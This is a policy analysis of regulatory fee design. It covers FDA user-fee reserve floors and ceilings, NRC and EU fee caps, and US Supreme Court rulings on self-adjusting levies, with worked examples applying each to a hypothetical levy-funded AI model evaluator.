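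The FDA's prescription-drug programme ended fiscal 2025 with $413.9 million of unspent fees, but it could not use about a quarter of that for new spending. The FDA plan breaks the balance down:

| End of fiscal 2025 | $m |
|---|---|
| All unspent fees | 413.94 |
| Fees that Congress never appropriated | -78.85 |
| Operating reserve, as the law counts it | 335.09 |
| Set aside for refunds to companies | About -25 to -30 |

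The $78.85 million comes from seven fiscal years between 1998 and 2009 in which the FDA collected more in fees than the appropriation acts had specified. Congress later changed the wording so that all the fees the FDA collects count as appropriated. The change did not make the older money available, and the FDA still doesn't know whether it will ever spend it.

The FDA can spend the other $335.09 million without a new vote by Congress, because fees remain available for drug review in any later year once Congress has appropriated them.

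### Floors and ceilings

A reserve floor is a balance below which the regulator raises its fees, and a ceiling is a balance above which it must cut them. The FDA measures its reserve like this:

weeks in reserve = forecast spendable carryover / (revenue target before this step / 52)

For animal drugs in fiscal 2027, the FDA's revenue target before the reserve adjustment was $38.2 million, or $733,911 a week. The FDA expected to start the year with $19.0 million in reserve, enough for 26 weeks. The ceiling was 18 weeks, or $13.2 million, so the FDA cut the target by the excess $5.8 million.

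The limits vary a good deal between programmes:

| Programme and fiscal year | Floor (weeks) | Ceiling (weeks) | Forecast reserve (weeks) | Change to the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescription drugs, 2026 | 10 | 14 | 10.3 | None |
| Generic drugs, 2026 | 10, optional | 12 | 9.8 | None |
| Biosimilars, 2026 | 10 | 21 | 23.7 | -$3.1m |
| Over-the-counter drugs, 2026 | 10, optional | 10 | 40.5 | -$23.9m |
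| Animal drugs, 2027 | 12 | 18 | 26.0 | -$5.8m |

Where the floor is optional, the FDA can choose whether to raise fees to reach it. The FDA's *Generic Drug User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025) forecast a reserve $2.6 million short of the ten-week floor and did not raise fees to make up the difference. The gap between the floor and the ceiling in that programme is only two weeks, or about $26 million, so a 4% error in forecasting a year's fees could move the reserve from one limit to the other.

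The programmes with few applications have higher reserve ceilings. In *Biosimilar User Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), the FDA predicted 17 applications, compared with hundreds for generic drugs. One postponed application makes a much bigger difference to a small programme, so small programmes have a better case for holding reserves that cover more weeks of operation.

Congress phased in some of these limits to avoid sudden changes in fees. The floor for prescription drugs rose from eight weeks in fiscal 2023 to nine in 2024 and ten in 2025. The ceiling for animal drugs is falling by two weeks a year, from 22 weeks in fiscal 2025 to 16 in 2028.

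These rules define a week of reserves as one fifty-second of the annual revenue target. In fiscal 2026, a week came to $29.1 million for the prescription-drug programme, but the FDA planned to spend only $26.7 million of fees a week. Its 14-week ceiling therefore allowed it to hold enough to cover a little over 15 weeks of planned fee spending.

### Why a floor doesn't guarantee a balance

The FDA sets prescription-drug fees in July, using the balance at the end of June and a forecast for the last three months of the year. The actual balance can turn out quite different:

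| Fiscal year | Floor ($m) | Added to the target for the reserve ($m) | Actual opening reserve ($m) | Actual weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 193.4 | 9.1 | 208.8 | 8.6 |
| 2024 | 235.2 | 0 | 196.7 | 7.5 |
| 2025 | 275.8 | 5.0 | 218.5 | 7.9 |
| 2026 | 291.4 | 0 | 335.1 | 11.5 |

The reserve started both fiscal 2024 and fiscal 2025 below the floor. For 2025 the FDA had added $5.0 million, which should have been just enough to reach the floor if its forecast was right, but the reserve started the year $57.3 million short.

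Application fees were a large source of error. The fees due in fiscal 2023 came in 39% below their share of the target, and those due in 2024 came in 25% below. Program fees beat their share by 5% and 6% in those two years, which made up for some of the loss. (In 2025 it was the program fees that fell short, by 5%.)

The reserve grew anyway, mostly because the FDA spent less than planned. From fiscal 2023 to 2025, it collected $149 million less than its revenue targets but spent $223 million less than those targets. It also recovered $52 million committed to contracts in earlier years but not used. Total carryover rose by $126 million, while the two target increases meant to build up the reserve accounted for only $14 million of revenue. The FDA lists trouble with hiring among the reasons for its history of underspending. In 2025 it filled 24 of its 82 planned new posts.

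By early 2026 the FDA expected the reserve to reach $522.4 million at the end of fiscal 2026, $93.7 million over the limit for 2027. It planned to spend 6% less on pay than the year before, while the inflation formula had raised the base of its revenue target by 5%. If the FDA cut its 2027 target by the full $93.7 million and made no workload adjustment, the target was about $1,540 million, 1% lower than in 2026. That would explain more than half of the 1.7% fall in the application fee, but only a small part of the 5.7% fall in the program fee.

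### A refund that more than doubled the next bill

Over-the-counter drug fees rose sharply in fiscal 2027 largely because the FDA had lowered the previous year's fees to return surplus reserves. Manufacturers used to pay these fees in June, eight months into the fiscal year, so the FDA kept an extra 35 weeks of money to last until then. When Congress renewed the programme, it moved the due date to October over two years. According to the FDA's *Over-the-Counter Monograph Drug Facility Fee Rates for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), this made the extra money unnecessary. The FDA expected to have $31.7 million in reserve, and the new ceiling was $7.8 million, so it subtracted the whole $23.9 million excess from its fiscal 2026 revenue target, reducing it from $40.8 million to $16.9 million.

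Garg Law (2026) reports that the yearly fee for a manufacturing plant fell by 49% in fiscal 2026. The new fee was $19,188, which implies a fee of about $37,600 in fiscal 2025. The fee then rose to $47,891 in fiscal 2027, and the FDA's *Over-The-Counter Monograph Drug User Fee Program (OMUFA)* page attributes the increase largely to the previous year's cut. Dividing the revenue target by the fee suggests that the number of payers also fell by about 12%.

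Without the refund, the 2026 fee would have been about $46,300, and the 2027 fee would have been only 3% higher. Spreading the refund equally over three years would have made the 2026 fee about $37,300, almost the same as in 2025. The phased ceiling for animal drugs partly follows this approach. Lachman Consultants' *FY2027 Animal Drug User Fees Announced* (2026) reports that all but one of the animal drug fees fell by 8% to 12%. Without the $5.8 million reserve cut, they would have risen by roughly 4% to 9%, and some of that increase will probably come once the excess reserve is gone.

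### How large a reserve should be

The right size for a reserve depends on how much the workload varies and how much each extra case costs. Suppose an evaluator has $40 million of fixed costs and expects 24 cases a year at $1.5 million each. It plans to spend $76 million, or $1.46 million a week, and collects exactly that through a levy.

Call the expected number of cases n and the cost of each one c. In a busy year the evaluator overspends by:

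shortfall = (actual cases - n) × c

The variance, v, measures how widely the number of cases spreads around n from year to year, and its square root is the standard deviation. If the number of cases roughly follows a bell curve, it stays below n plus 1.645 standard deviations in 95% of years. So the reserve that covers 95% of years is:

reserve = 1.645 × c × √v

| Variance | Reserve | Weeks of spending | Busiest year it covers |
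|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | $12.1m | 8.3 | 32 cases |
| 96 | $24.2m | 16.5 | 40 cases |

The variance should equal the mean if cases arrive independently at a steady average rate. If they came in batches of four, for instance because developers hurried to answer each other's releases, the variance would be four times as large. The reserve would only double, because the formula uses the square root of the variance.

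A 14-week ceiling like the one for prescription drugs would allow this evaluator to hold up to $20.5 million. That would be more than enough if releases are independent, but if they come in batches of four, it would be enough in about 92% of years. A ceiling copied from another regulator could therefore be too low.

Small programmes need more weeks of reserve because of the same square root. An evaluator with 600 independent cases a year and the same split between fixed and per-case costs would need 1.7 weeks instead of 8.3.

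The way the evaluator charges matters as much as the variance. If it also charges a service fee, s, for each case and sets the levy to cover the rest of its planned spending, the formula becomes:

reserve = 1.645 × (difference between c and s) × √v

An evaluator funded entirely by service fees would have to charge $3.17 million per case. It would run short in quiet years, because each missing case would reduce its income by $1.67 million more than it reduced testing costs. If the number of cases per year had a variance of 24, the evaluator would need a reserve of $13.4 million, slightly more than under the levy. If it instead charged developers the $1.5 million that each case costs and recovered the $40 million of fixed costs through a levy, changes in volume would not affect its balance. It would then need no reserve against them, as long as its estimate of the cost per case was right.

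### Risks outside the formula

The first risk is variation in the cost per case. Suppose its standard deviation is 20%, or $0.3 million. If each model's cost varies independently, expensive and cheap cases mostly offset each other, and the reserve only has to grow from $12.1 million to $12.3 million. If a new kind of test makes every case more expensive in the same year, the evaluator needs a reserve of $17.1 million, or 11.7 weeks. A shared increase seems more likely for AI models, since an evaluator would usually apply a new test to all of them.

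The formula also assumes that the reserve is full at the start of each year. To cover the combined shortfall of three years without refilling it, the evaluator would need √3 times as much, or $20.9 million. Even that is enough only if the forecast is right on average. If the true number of cases is 30 a year instead of 24, the evaluator loses $9 million every year and uses up a $12.1 million reserve in the second year. No reserve of a sensible size can keep covering losses from a forecast that is always too low, so the evaluator has to correct the forecast, and the reserve gives it about a year to do that.

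With only a few payers, the largest risk may be a missed payment rather than a change in workload. If five developers share the $76 million equally and one fails to pay, the evaluator loses $15.2 million, which is more than its reserve for a variance of 24.

The reserve the evaluator needs also depends on when the levy is due. If it spent evenly through the year but collected the levy 35 weeks in, it would need about $51 million to cover its costs until then. Collecting the levy on the first day of the year would remove that need at no cost to the evaluator, but developers would have to pay earlier.

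Building the $12.1 million reserve over three years would also add about $4 million a year, or 5%, to the levy. If five developers shared the increase equally, each would pay about $0.8 million more a year until the reserve was full.

### Six weeks without an appropriation

A government shutdown can stop a fee-funded regulator's income even when its payers are ready. According to the FDA, prescription-drug program fees are due on the later of October 1 and the first business day after Congress enacts an appropriations act that covers them. In 2025 a shutdown began on October 1 and ended on November 12, when the president signed the act that ended it. The FDA therefore had to wait about six weeks for most of the $1,245 million in fees it expected for the year.

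The prescription-drug reserve was large enough for that. At the rate planned for fiscal 2026, six weeks of fee-funded spending comes to about $160 million, roughly half of the $335.1 million the FDA had available when the shutdown began. At that rate, the money would have lasted until late December, and the smaller reserve of a year earlier would have lasted about eight weeks. The FDA's actual spending during the shutdown may have been lower than planned.

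The reserve covers only the part of drug review that fees pay for. In fiscal 2025, tax money had to supply at least $287.6 million, about a sixth of the total, and a government shutdown also cuts off new tax money.

The type of fee also affects how much a regulator loses. The FDA's program fees came due late, but companies still owed them in full. The NRC, which bills by the hour, could not charge for hours its staff had not worked. An AI evaluator that depended on annual appropriations could lose service fees in the same way, and developers might keep releasing models while its testers were furloughed.

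### Overcharging and diversion

Payers can object that a reserve is overcharging, because the regulator collects more than it needs and keeps the difference, and that legislators may want the money for something else. The usual reply is that a ceiling limits how much the regulator can hold, and any excess is returned automatically.

The reply answers the charge of overcharging fairly well. The FDA was required to make the three cuts in the table of limits, which took $32.8 million off what payers owed. The 2027 target for over-the-counter plants, $37.0 million, was also below that year's base of $40.6 million. Lachman Consultants' *FDA Announces Over-the-Counter Drug Monograph User Fees for FY 2027* notes that the ten-week limit still applied. The FDA had therefore probably found more money to return.

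But lowering next year's fee benefits only those who pay next year. A plant that had paid for over-the-counter drug oversight since fiscal 2021 and left the business before January 2025 owed no fee for 2026, so it got nothing back, while a plant that had just entered the business got the full discount. Keeping a separate account for each payer, as FERC does for utilities, would fix this and would cost little with five AI developers.

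A ceiling also doesn't apply to money that the regulator can't spend. The FDA excludes the $78.85 million when it measures its reserve, so the ceiling will never force it to return that money to the drug companies that paid it. They can get it back only if Congress acts.

A ceiling helps much less against diversion. It limits how much legislators could take, since 14 weeks is about 27% of a year's target, but it doesn't stop them from taking it. In most of the cases described so far, Congress kept an agency from using its fees, as with the SEC's $6.6 billion and the FDA's older fees. The closest case to open diversion is the $12.4 million of unspent balances that Congress told the NRC to use for a university programme in fiscal 2026.

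Legislators can also divert fees indirectly, by cutting an agency's tax funding because it has fee money to fall back on. The prescription-drug law guards against this by letting the FDA spend fees in a given year only if it also spends a minimum amount of tax money on drug review. The minimum is the $148.0 million it spent in fiscal 1997, raised in line with consumer prices, which comes to $295.0 million for fiscal 2026.

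This protection can leave less money for the rest of the agency. The FDA warns that it may have to cut other activities to reach the minimum for drug review in years when Congress doesn't cover inflation and pay rises. An AI evaluator inside a larger agency could force similar cuts to that agency's other work. An evaluator funded wholly by a levy would have no tax money to protect, but it would depend more on wording that lets it keep its fees and spend them without a further vote. The FDA lacked such wording for the $78.85 million.

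## Fee caps and who pays for an overrun

A fee cap is a legal limit on what a regulator can charge a payer. If the regulator's work costs more than the cap, someone else has to pay the difference.

| What the cap limits | Example | Who pays the cost above the cap |
|---|---|---|
| A payer's yearly levy | NRC annual fee for a reactor | Unsettled, since the fee is below the cap |
| The charge for one piece of work | NRC fee for reviewing an application | Probably taxpayers, unless the applicant caused the overrun |
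| A share of the payer's income | EU fee on large online platforms | Apparently other platforms |

### Capping the yearly levy

NEIMA limits the annual fee for an operating reactor to its fiscal 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. For fiscal 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission puts that limit at $6.537 million. The actual fee is $5.554 million, which is $983,000 below the limit, so the cap has no effect this year.

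Reactor closures could change that. If 15 of the 95 reactors closed and the cost of regulating the class stayed the same, the other 80 would each owe $6.595 million, and the cap would leave the NRC about $4.6 million short. Without closures, the fee would reach the cap in about 12 years if it kept rising at this year's rate of 4.4% and inflation was 3%.

It isn't clear who would pay if costs exceeded the cap. NEIMA requires the NRC to recover its costs "to the maximum extent practicable" and applies the same qualification to the cap. The NRC could charge more than the cap, leave the excess to taxpayers by excluding it from fee recovery, or shift it to other classes of licensee. Shifting it would be hard to reconcile with NEIMA's requirement that annual fees reflect the cost of regulating those who pay them.

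The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) caps annual fees for small firms below what some of them would otherwise owe, and taxpayers cover the difference. The NRC considered basing fees on how much radioactive material a firm holds or how often the firm uses it, but decided that a maximum fee was a better way to help small firms.

A yearly cap would bind much sooner in an industry with few payers. The reactor fee can rise by about 18% before it reaches its limit, but when one of five equal payers leaves, the other four must each pay 25% more to raise the same total. If an AI evaluator needed $10 million from five developers and its fee could also rise by only 18%, it could collect only about $9.4 million after one left.

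### Capping the price of one review

In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to set fixed deadlines for its licensing decisions and to enforce them with fixed caps on service fees. The NRC has set the caps but left the deadlines to a later rule. The caps do not apply until October 1, 2026, so they have no track record yet.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission calculates a cap for each category of application:

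category cap = staff hours × hourly rate + contract costs

It publishes one cap at the standard rate of $337 an hour and, for some categories, another at the advanced-reactor rate of $154. If both caps assume the same work, dividing the difference between them by $183 gives the number of staff hours the NRC had in mind:

| Application | Cap at $337 an hour ($m) | Cap at $154 an hour ($m) | Implied hours |
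|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a new standard design | 32.656 | 16.552 | 88,000 |
| Licence to build and run a reactor, with nothing approved in advance | 30.145 | 14.590 | 85,000 |
| The same licence, with the site and design already approved | 14.980 | 7.660 | 40,000 |
| Early approval of a site | 8.066 | 4.772 | 18,000 |

The 85,000 hours are about 57 people's direct work for a year. The remaining $1.5 million of that cap is for contracts.

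These caps limit hours more than prices, because the NRC will update them every year when its hourly rate changes. If the rate rose by another $20, the cap on the 85,000-hour licence would rise by $1.7 million for new applicants. An applicant whose review had already begun would keep the old cap, and the NRC would have to absorb any increase that took the bill above that cap.

The NRC also deliberately sets the category caps high, because each has to cover the range of applications in its category. One commenter objected that a very small reactor gets the same cap as a large one. The NRC addresses this with a tailored cap, a smaller cap that it sets for a particular application after accepting the application as complete. The lower of the two caps applies. Applications that the NRC accepted before October 2026 also get a tailored cap.

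The tailored cap will therefore probably matter more than the published one. But the NRC sets it, so a cautious manager there has a reason to set it somewhat above the expected cost. An applicant that thinks its cap is too high has 45 days to dispute it.

The caps start when the NRC accepts a complete application, so the applicant still pays in full for earlier meetings and the completeness check. Some commenters asked the NRC to start the cap at submission, but it refused because it can't judge the work involved until it has a complete application. A regulator under pressure to stay below its caps could move work into the uncapped period.

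### When the cap can rise

The NRC can raise a cap only for "applicant failure", which has to meet all three parts of a definition:

- A diligent applicant could reasonably have controlled what went wrong.
- The NRC did not cause it.
- It will cause substantial delay or require significantly more resources.

An applicant's request that the NRC pause its review is one example. A government shutdown doesn't count, because applicants can't control it. If there is a failure, the NRC must set the new cap at the lowest practicable amount that accounts for it.

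The definition does not cover extra work that is nobody's fault. Suppose the NRC finds an unexpected safety question in a new design, and the review takes 100,000 hours instead of 85,000. The extra 15,000 hours cost $5.1 million at the standard rate. If a diligent applicant could not have foreseen the question, the cap does not rise.

Without a special rule, the residual fee could pass that cost on to other licensees. Divided among the 95 operating reactors, it would come to about $53,000 each. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has ruled this out. If the applicant didn't cause the overrun, neither it nor any other licensee will pay for it through service fees or annual fees. The NRC says it can deal with such a cost under NEIMA's exclusions from fee recovery, so taxpayers would probably pay.

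### The dispute over the NRC's caps

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that supports new nuclear energy, opposed the caps when the NRC proposed them, even though the caps would lower costs for the kind of company it wants to help.

The Nuclear Innovation Alliance's *Public Comment on NRC's Fee Schedules* (2026) argues that Congress has authorised particular kinds of fee relief, which do not include caps on service fees. Congress capped annual fees for reactors and cut the hourly rate for advanced-reactor applicants. The 1952 fee law lets agencies consider fairness and the public interest, but the alliance says the NRC used only historical costs. The executive order cannot authorise caps on service fees, since it applies only as far as existing law and available appropriations allow.

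The alliance also objected that nobody had provided money for overruns. The Antideficiency Act, which penalises federal employees for spending money that Congress has not appropriated, could make staff reluctant to work on anything that might exceed a cap, and they might reject difficult applications as a result. Because the cap can rise only if the applicant is at fault, the regulator and the applicant would each have a reason to blame the other when a review ran long.

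The Nuclear Regulatory Commission replied that the caps are lawful because NEIMA requires cost recovery only as far as practicable and allows exclusions. It does not expect to exceed a cap unless the applicant is at fault, but it will finish the review if it does. It also rejected the argument about incentives, arguing that caps will push staff to find important safety issues early and that applicants will want to avoid a failure that raises their bill.

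The reply on funding is stronger than the alliance acknowledges. Congress appropriates even the part of the NRC's budget that fees repay, so staff who work past a cap are arguably still spending appropriated money. An exclusion would then affect who repays the Treasury, but it wouldn't give the NRC more staff. The 15,000 extra hours in the example would have to come from other work, and if that work was billable, the NRC would lose those fees as well.

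The reply on incentives is weaker because the NRC offers no evidence for it, though the alliance's predictions are also untested. The alliance recommended that the NRC first set its deadlines and gain experience in meeting them. That seems right, since a regulator can't know where to set a cap until it knows how long its faster reviews will take.

### Capping the levy as a share of profit

The EU's Digital Services Act sets rules for online platforms. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, supervises the largest ones and charges them for it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/1127* (2023), it estimates next year's costs and divides them among the services it has designated as very large, mostly according to how many people in the EU use each one every month. A limit then applies to each company:

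fee = the smaller of (user-based share of estimated costs) and (0.05% × last year's worldwide profit)

For a company with a user-based share of €11 million, the limit lowers the fee only if the company's profit is below €22 billion. A company that made a loss pays nothing, however many users it has.

The limit protects each company but does not cap the total. The Commission charged €58.2 million in 2024 for its work in 2025, according to europe.pub. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) puts the costs covered by those fees at €42.56 million. The Commission therefore charged about €15.6 million more than it needed, partly because it hired staff later than planned.

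Meta and TikTok challenged their 2023 fees in court. They argued that the method unfairly burdened profitable companies while exempting loss-making ones, according to Catenaa's *Meta, TikTok win EU court fight over tech fees* (2025). TikTok also argued that part of the article applying the profit limit breaks the rule that fees must be proportionate to user numbers. That complaint makes sense if the Commission charges other companies for what it can't collect from one.

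### Why the court annulled the fees

The companies won in September 2025, but on different grounds. To count users, the Commission had relied on data from two outside firms, Sensor Tower and Similarweb. In *TikTok Technology v Commission* (2025), the EU General Court accepted that the Commission could use one common method, since the platforms counted their users in different ways. But the law requires the Commission to put its method in a delegated act, a type of regulation that the European Parliament or the member states' governments can block. The Commission had avoided that scrutiny by attaching the method to each company's bill instead.

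The companies didn't get their money back. The court found no error in the obligation to pay, so it kept the annulled decisions in force while the Commission corrected the procedure. According to *Digital Services Act* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the two cases, the decisions can stay in force for at most 12 months after the judgments become final. The parties had two months and ten days to appeal. If nobody did, the Commission has until about November 20, 2026, to correct the procedure.

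A Commission spokesperson called the change "a purely formal correction" and said the Commission would adopt a delegated act and new fee decisions, according to Arbiterz's *Meta, TikTok Win EU Tech Fee Court Battle*. It isn't clear whether it has done so, and in March 2026 it was still reporting on fees it had charged in 2025 under the 2023 regulation. That month, documents in the EU's Official Journal showed new cases by Meta, Google, Amazon, TikTok and Stripchat, according to MLex's *Big tech's action to contest DSA supervisory fee* (2026). The cases challenge both the user counts and the use of a whole corporate group's profit, so the dispute over the profit limit is still open.

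### What a profit cap would do to an AI levy

Suppose an AI evaluator needs $50 million a year and divides it equally among five developers, with the EU's limit of 0.05% of profit. Two of the developers are running at a loss:

| Developer | Profit last year ($bn) | Limit ($m) | Fee if taxpayers cover the gap ($m) | Fee if other developers cover it ($m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 50 | 10 | 24.5 |
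| B | 60 | 30 | 10 | 24.5 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D | Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| E | Loss | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 81 | 21 | 50 |

Either taxpayers cover $29 million, or A and B pay almost two and a half times their equal share. Even redistribution might not cover the full cost. If A's profit fell to $20 billion, the five companies together could owe at most $41 million, leaving the evaluator at least $9 million short even though its work hadn't changed.

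Profit is also a poor guide to how much testing a developer needs. Training a new model is expensive, and to the extent that this spending reduces reported profit, a company that trains more models would tend to pay less. A and B might earn most of their money from advertising or office software and end up paying to test the models of competitors that invest only in AI.

The amount a company pays would depend heavily on whether the limit uses its own profit or its group's. If the limit used only the profit of the company that develops the model, A could put its AI work in a loss-making subsidiary and pay nothing. If it used the group's profit, A would pay in full while an independent developer with an identical model paid nothing. Under a limit based on revenue, loss-making developers would still pay something, but someone else would have to cover whatever the limit left unpaid.

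### Do caps make a regulator more efficient?

The case for caps is that a regulator that can bill for every hour has little reason to save any. A cap gives it a reason only if the cap is lower than what the regulator would otherwise have spent. The reactor cap is not that low today, and the NRC's category caps will not be low enough for simple applications unless the tailored caps are tight.

The regulator must also lose something when its costs exceed the cap. If taxpayers automatically cover every overrun, the cap shifts the excess to them and gives the regulator little reason to save. A regulator that gets no outside money for overruns has a strong reason to economise, but it may do so by neglecting other work.

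A fee cap is useful only if the savings come from waste. Some of the hours in a long review are lost to duplicated effort or slow management, but others are spent following up a worrying result, and a cap limits both. Unless someone outside the regulator checks the quality of its reviews, the easiest way to stay under the cap is to review less thoroughly. An overrun is visible immediately, but the problems a review misses may not appear for years.

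The NRC's recent experience suggests that caps aren't necessary for efficiency. It cut the hours spent on licence renewals before any cap on service fees applied. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance also credits the ADVANCE Act and the wider reforms with large savings in staff time. Caps might add to those savings, but the NRC set them to reflect gains it already expected, so staying under them won't prove that the caps caused any savings.

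The risk to thoroughness would be greater for an AI evaluator, because early results can reveal a need for more testing. Suppose the evaluator can charge at most $1.5 million per model and plans to spend $1.2 million. Early results suggest that one model can break into well-defended computer networks, and finding out how reliably it does so would cost another $0.8 million. The total would exceed the cap by $0.5 million, which the evaluator would have to find elsewhere. It would lose money only on the models that most need testing. A fault rule like the NRC's wouldn't help, since the developer may have cooperated fully.

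An evaluator could keep the cap and have all developers pay for overruns through the levy, which is the opposite of the NRC's rule. If three models a year each went $0.5 million over the cap, the overruns would total $1.5 million, or $300,000 for each of five developers. The cap would work like insurance. Each developer would know the most it could owe for a test, and the evaluator could follow up a bad result without first establishing who was responsible for the extra cost. The evaluator would also have less reason to save money, so someone else would need to check its spending.

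## Who controls the formula, and whether it restrains costs

A cap limits what one firm pays, but it doesn't determine who sets the regulator's total spending or who can change the fee formula.

Congress votes on the NRC's budget every year, and the fee formula only spreads the recoverable part among licensees. The NRC can change how it divides the costs, but it can't use the formula to increase its budget.

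For prescription drugs, the FDA negotiates a package with industry every five years, and Congress writes the resulting fee formula into law. Until the next renewal, the formula moves the revenue target up or down. Congress still has to pass an appropriations act each year before the FDA can use the money, but it doesn't have to choose a new amount.

The Comptroller of the Currency has the most freedom in setting its charges. By law, the office may collect from national banks whatever it "determines is necessary or appropriate" for its work. In *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court cited this power as one of many that Congress has granted without setting a figure.

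| | NRC | FDA drug fees | Comptroller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides the total | Congress, every year | Congress, through a five-year formula | The Comptroller |
| Who decides how to divide it | The NRC, within limits set by Congress | Congress | The Comptroller |
| Payers' main influence | Comments on the yearly fee rule | Negotiations before each renewal | The option of giving up a national charter |

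### What US law allows

Four Supreme Court rulings bear on whether a levy can adjust itself without a new vote.

In the earliest case, *National Cable Television Assn., Inc. v. United States* (1974), the Supreme Court stopped a regulator from building a levy on a general fee law. The FCC estimated that regulating cable television cost it $1,145,400 a year, and it charged cable systems 30 cents per subscriber, which would have raised almost exactly that amount. It relied on the 1952 act that lets agencies charge identifiable recipients for services. The Court rejected the method because a fee under that act must be based on the service's value to the firm that pays, and some of the spending on cable regulation benefits the public, "unless the entire regulatory scheme is a failure". The majority thought charging firms for that part looked like taxation, and doubted that Congress had delegated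 that power in a general law. Justice Marshall wrote separately that he had no doubt Congress could authorise annual charges of this kind.

An AI evaluator therefore couldn't rely on the 1952 act to recover its whole budget. It would need a statute that clearly makes developers pay for work that benefits everyone.

Congress passed a statute of that kind in 1986, telling the Department of Transportation to charge pipeline operators the full cost of two safety programmes. Mid-America Pipeline paid its $53,023.52 under protest and sued, arguing that the charge was a tax and that Congress can delegate its taxing power only with unusually strict guidelines. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline Co* (1989), the Supreme Court unanimously rejected that stricter standard. It found nothing in the Constitution's text or in past practice that required treating the taxing power differently. The ordinary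 test therefore applied whether the charge was a fee or a tax, and Congress had to give only enough guidance for a court to tell whether the agency had obeyed.

The pipeline law easily passed the court's test. The department could charge only firms covered by the two programmes and spend the money only on those programmes. It had to base the fees on pipeline miles, the volume carried over those miles, revenue or a combination of these, and it couldn't set them case by case. It also couldn't collect more than 105% of what Congress had appropriated. The court narrowed its 1974 ruling to require only that Congress clearly state its intention to charge firms for work that benefits the public.

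The same reasoning protects the NRC's annual fee. Challengers argued that the NRC could recover only the cost of services to identifiable beneficiaries. The Justice Department (1988) described the two fee laws as similar.

Under *Skinner*, the rate of an AI levy can change without a vote if the statute fixes who pays, what the money is for and how the charge is measured. But Congress still controlled the pipeline budget in that case. If it appropriated $10 million, the department could collect at most $10.5 million in fees. The ruling therefore gives less direct support to an evaluator that sets its own budget.

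The third case was about spending. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) draws its money from the earnings of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Its director decides how much it reasonably needs, up to an inflation-adjusted cap that stood at about $734 million in fiscal 2022. Associations of payday lenders argued that this wasn't a valid appropriation because the agency chose the amount and the funding never expired. The Supreme Court held in 2024 that an appropriation only has to identify a source of public money and authorise spending it for designated purposes. It based this on the Constitution's wording and on English, colonial and early American practice. The first Congress, for example, let the customs service and the post office fund themselves indefinitely from what they collected, according to Justia's summary of *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau v. Community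 Financial Services Assn. of America, Ltd* (2024).

Congress could therefore give an evaluator standing permission to spend its levy. A cap would make that permission legally safer, because the court was considering a capped amount. But the post office example suggests the law doesn't strictly require one.

The 2025 case involved the charge most like a self-adjusting levy. Telecoms companies pay a percentage of their revenue into the Universal Service Fund, and the FCC resets that percentage every quarter. The challengers argued that Congress had to set a rate or a maximum, but the Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3. The challengers' test would have allowed a law that let the FCC collect up to $5 trillion but not one that set tight limits in words. The statute tells the FCC to collect a "sufficient" amount, and the majority read that word as a ceiling as well as a floor. The ceiling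 is meaningful only because the statute also defines whom the fund must help and with what kinds of service.

Congress needn't put a number in an AI levy, but it does need to define the work the levy funds. A levy "sufficient to test models above a stated threshold for listed dangers" would be much safer than one "sufficient to evaluate AI," which would invite a legal challenge. The three dissenters wanted a rate or a cap, so adding a realistic cap would help protect the levy if a future court agreed with them. Justice Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, also wrote that delegating power to independent agencies raises substantial constitutional questions. An evaluator outside the president's control might therefore be more vulnerable to a challenge over its independence than to one over its levy.

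The court also allowed a private company to prepare the cost and revenue projections, because the FCC makes the final decision. A private testing body could do the same for an AI levy, but it couldn't set the rate. (The later appeals court ruling that the FCC lacked authority to create that company is a good reason to authorise any such body in the statute.)

### When the regulator doesn't ask for its money

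Standing funding protects a regulator from an annual vote on its budget, but the regulator's own head can still choose not to request the money. In November 2025 the Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, concluded that the Federal Reserve's "combined earnings" meant its profits after interest costs. The Federal Reserve was making a loss on that measure, so the CFPB's acting director, Russell Vought, declined to request more money from it.

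Three federal district courts have rejected that reading, according to the National Law Review's *Third District Court Rejects OLC’s Interpretation of CFPB Funding Statute*. In the latest ruling, in September 2026, the judge held that "earnings" means revenue before expenses and that the director must request what the bureau needs. That ruling was the first of the three to also find a constitutional violation, according to Legal 500's *Court Vacates CFPB Director’s Bid To Zero Out Funds* (2026). The bureau has appealed an earlier ruling, so the dispute may not be over, as Ballard Spahr's *CFPB Surprisingly Appeals Judge Davila’s Funding Decision to the Ninth Circuit* (2026) reports.

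An AI levy could avoid this weakness if the statute required the evaluator to bill developers every year and applied the previous year's amount, adjusted for inflation, whenever the evaluator's head did not set a new one.

### Does automatic recovery weaken cost control?

The argument that it does has three premises:

1. The people who set the budget don't pay it.
2. The firms that pay can't leave.
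3. The formula collects more when measured workload rises, and that measure depends partly on how the regulator staffs its work.
4. So nobody who could hold costs down has much reason to.

The premise about budget-setters fits Congress and the NRC, since cutting a recoverable cost saves the Treasury nothing. The fiscal 2026 figures also fit it, but only after adjusting for a change in who pays, and one year is weak evidence. Congress had just moved the overhead on advanced-reactor reviews, $19.4 million, from firms to taxpayers. Including that change, the costs that firms pay rose by 1.5% and the costs that taxpayers pay rose by 11.3%. If the overhead had stayed recoverable, firms' costs would have risen by 3.9% and taxpayers' would have fallen by 2.8%.

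Lobbying by fee payers seems to shift a regulator's costs more than it reduces them. A reactor owner that pays the NRC more than $5 million a year has far more reason to study the agency's budget than any taxpayer does. Licensees have had some success in Congress, which cut the recovery percentage and later capped the annual fee for reactors. But neither change required the NRC to spend less. The percentage cut moved costs to taxpayers, and the reactor fee is below its cap.

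Some firms can leave their regulator. A national bank can switch to a state charter, and Connecticut's users of radioactive materials left the NRC when their state took over regulating them. But leaving did little to restrain the NRC, because the total that the remaining users owed still went up. The threat of leaving would also be a bad way to discipline an AI evaluator, because an evaluator that loses income when developers leave has a reason to go easy on them.

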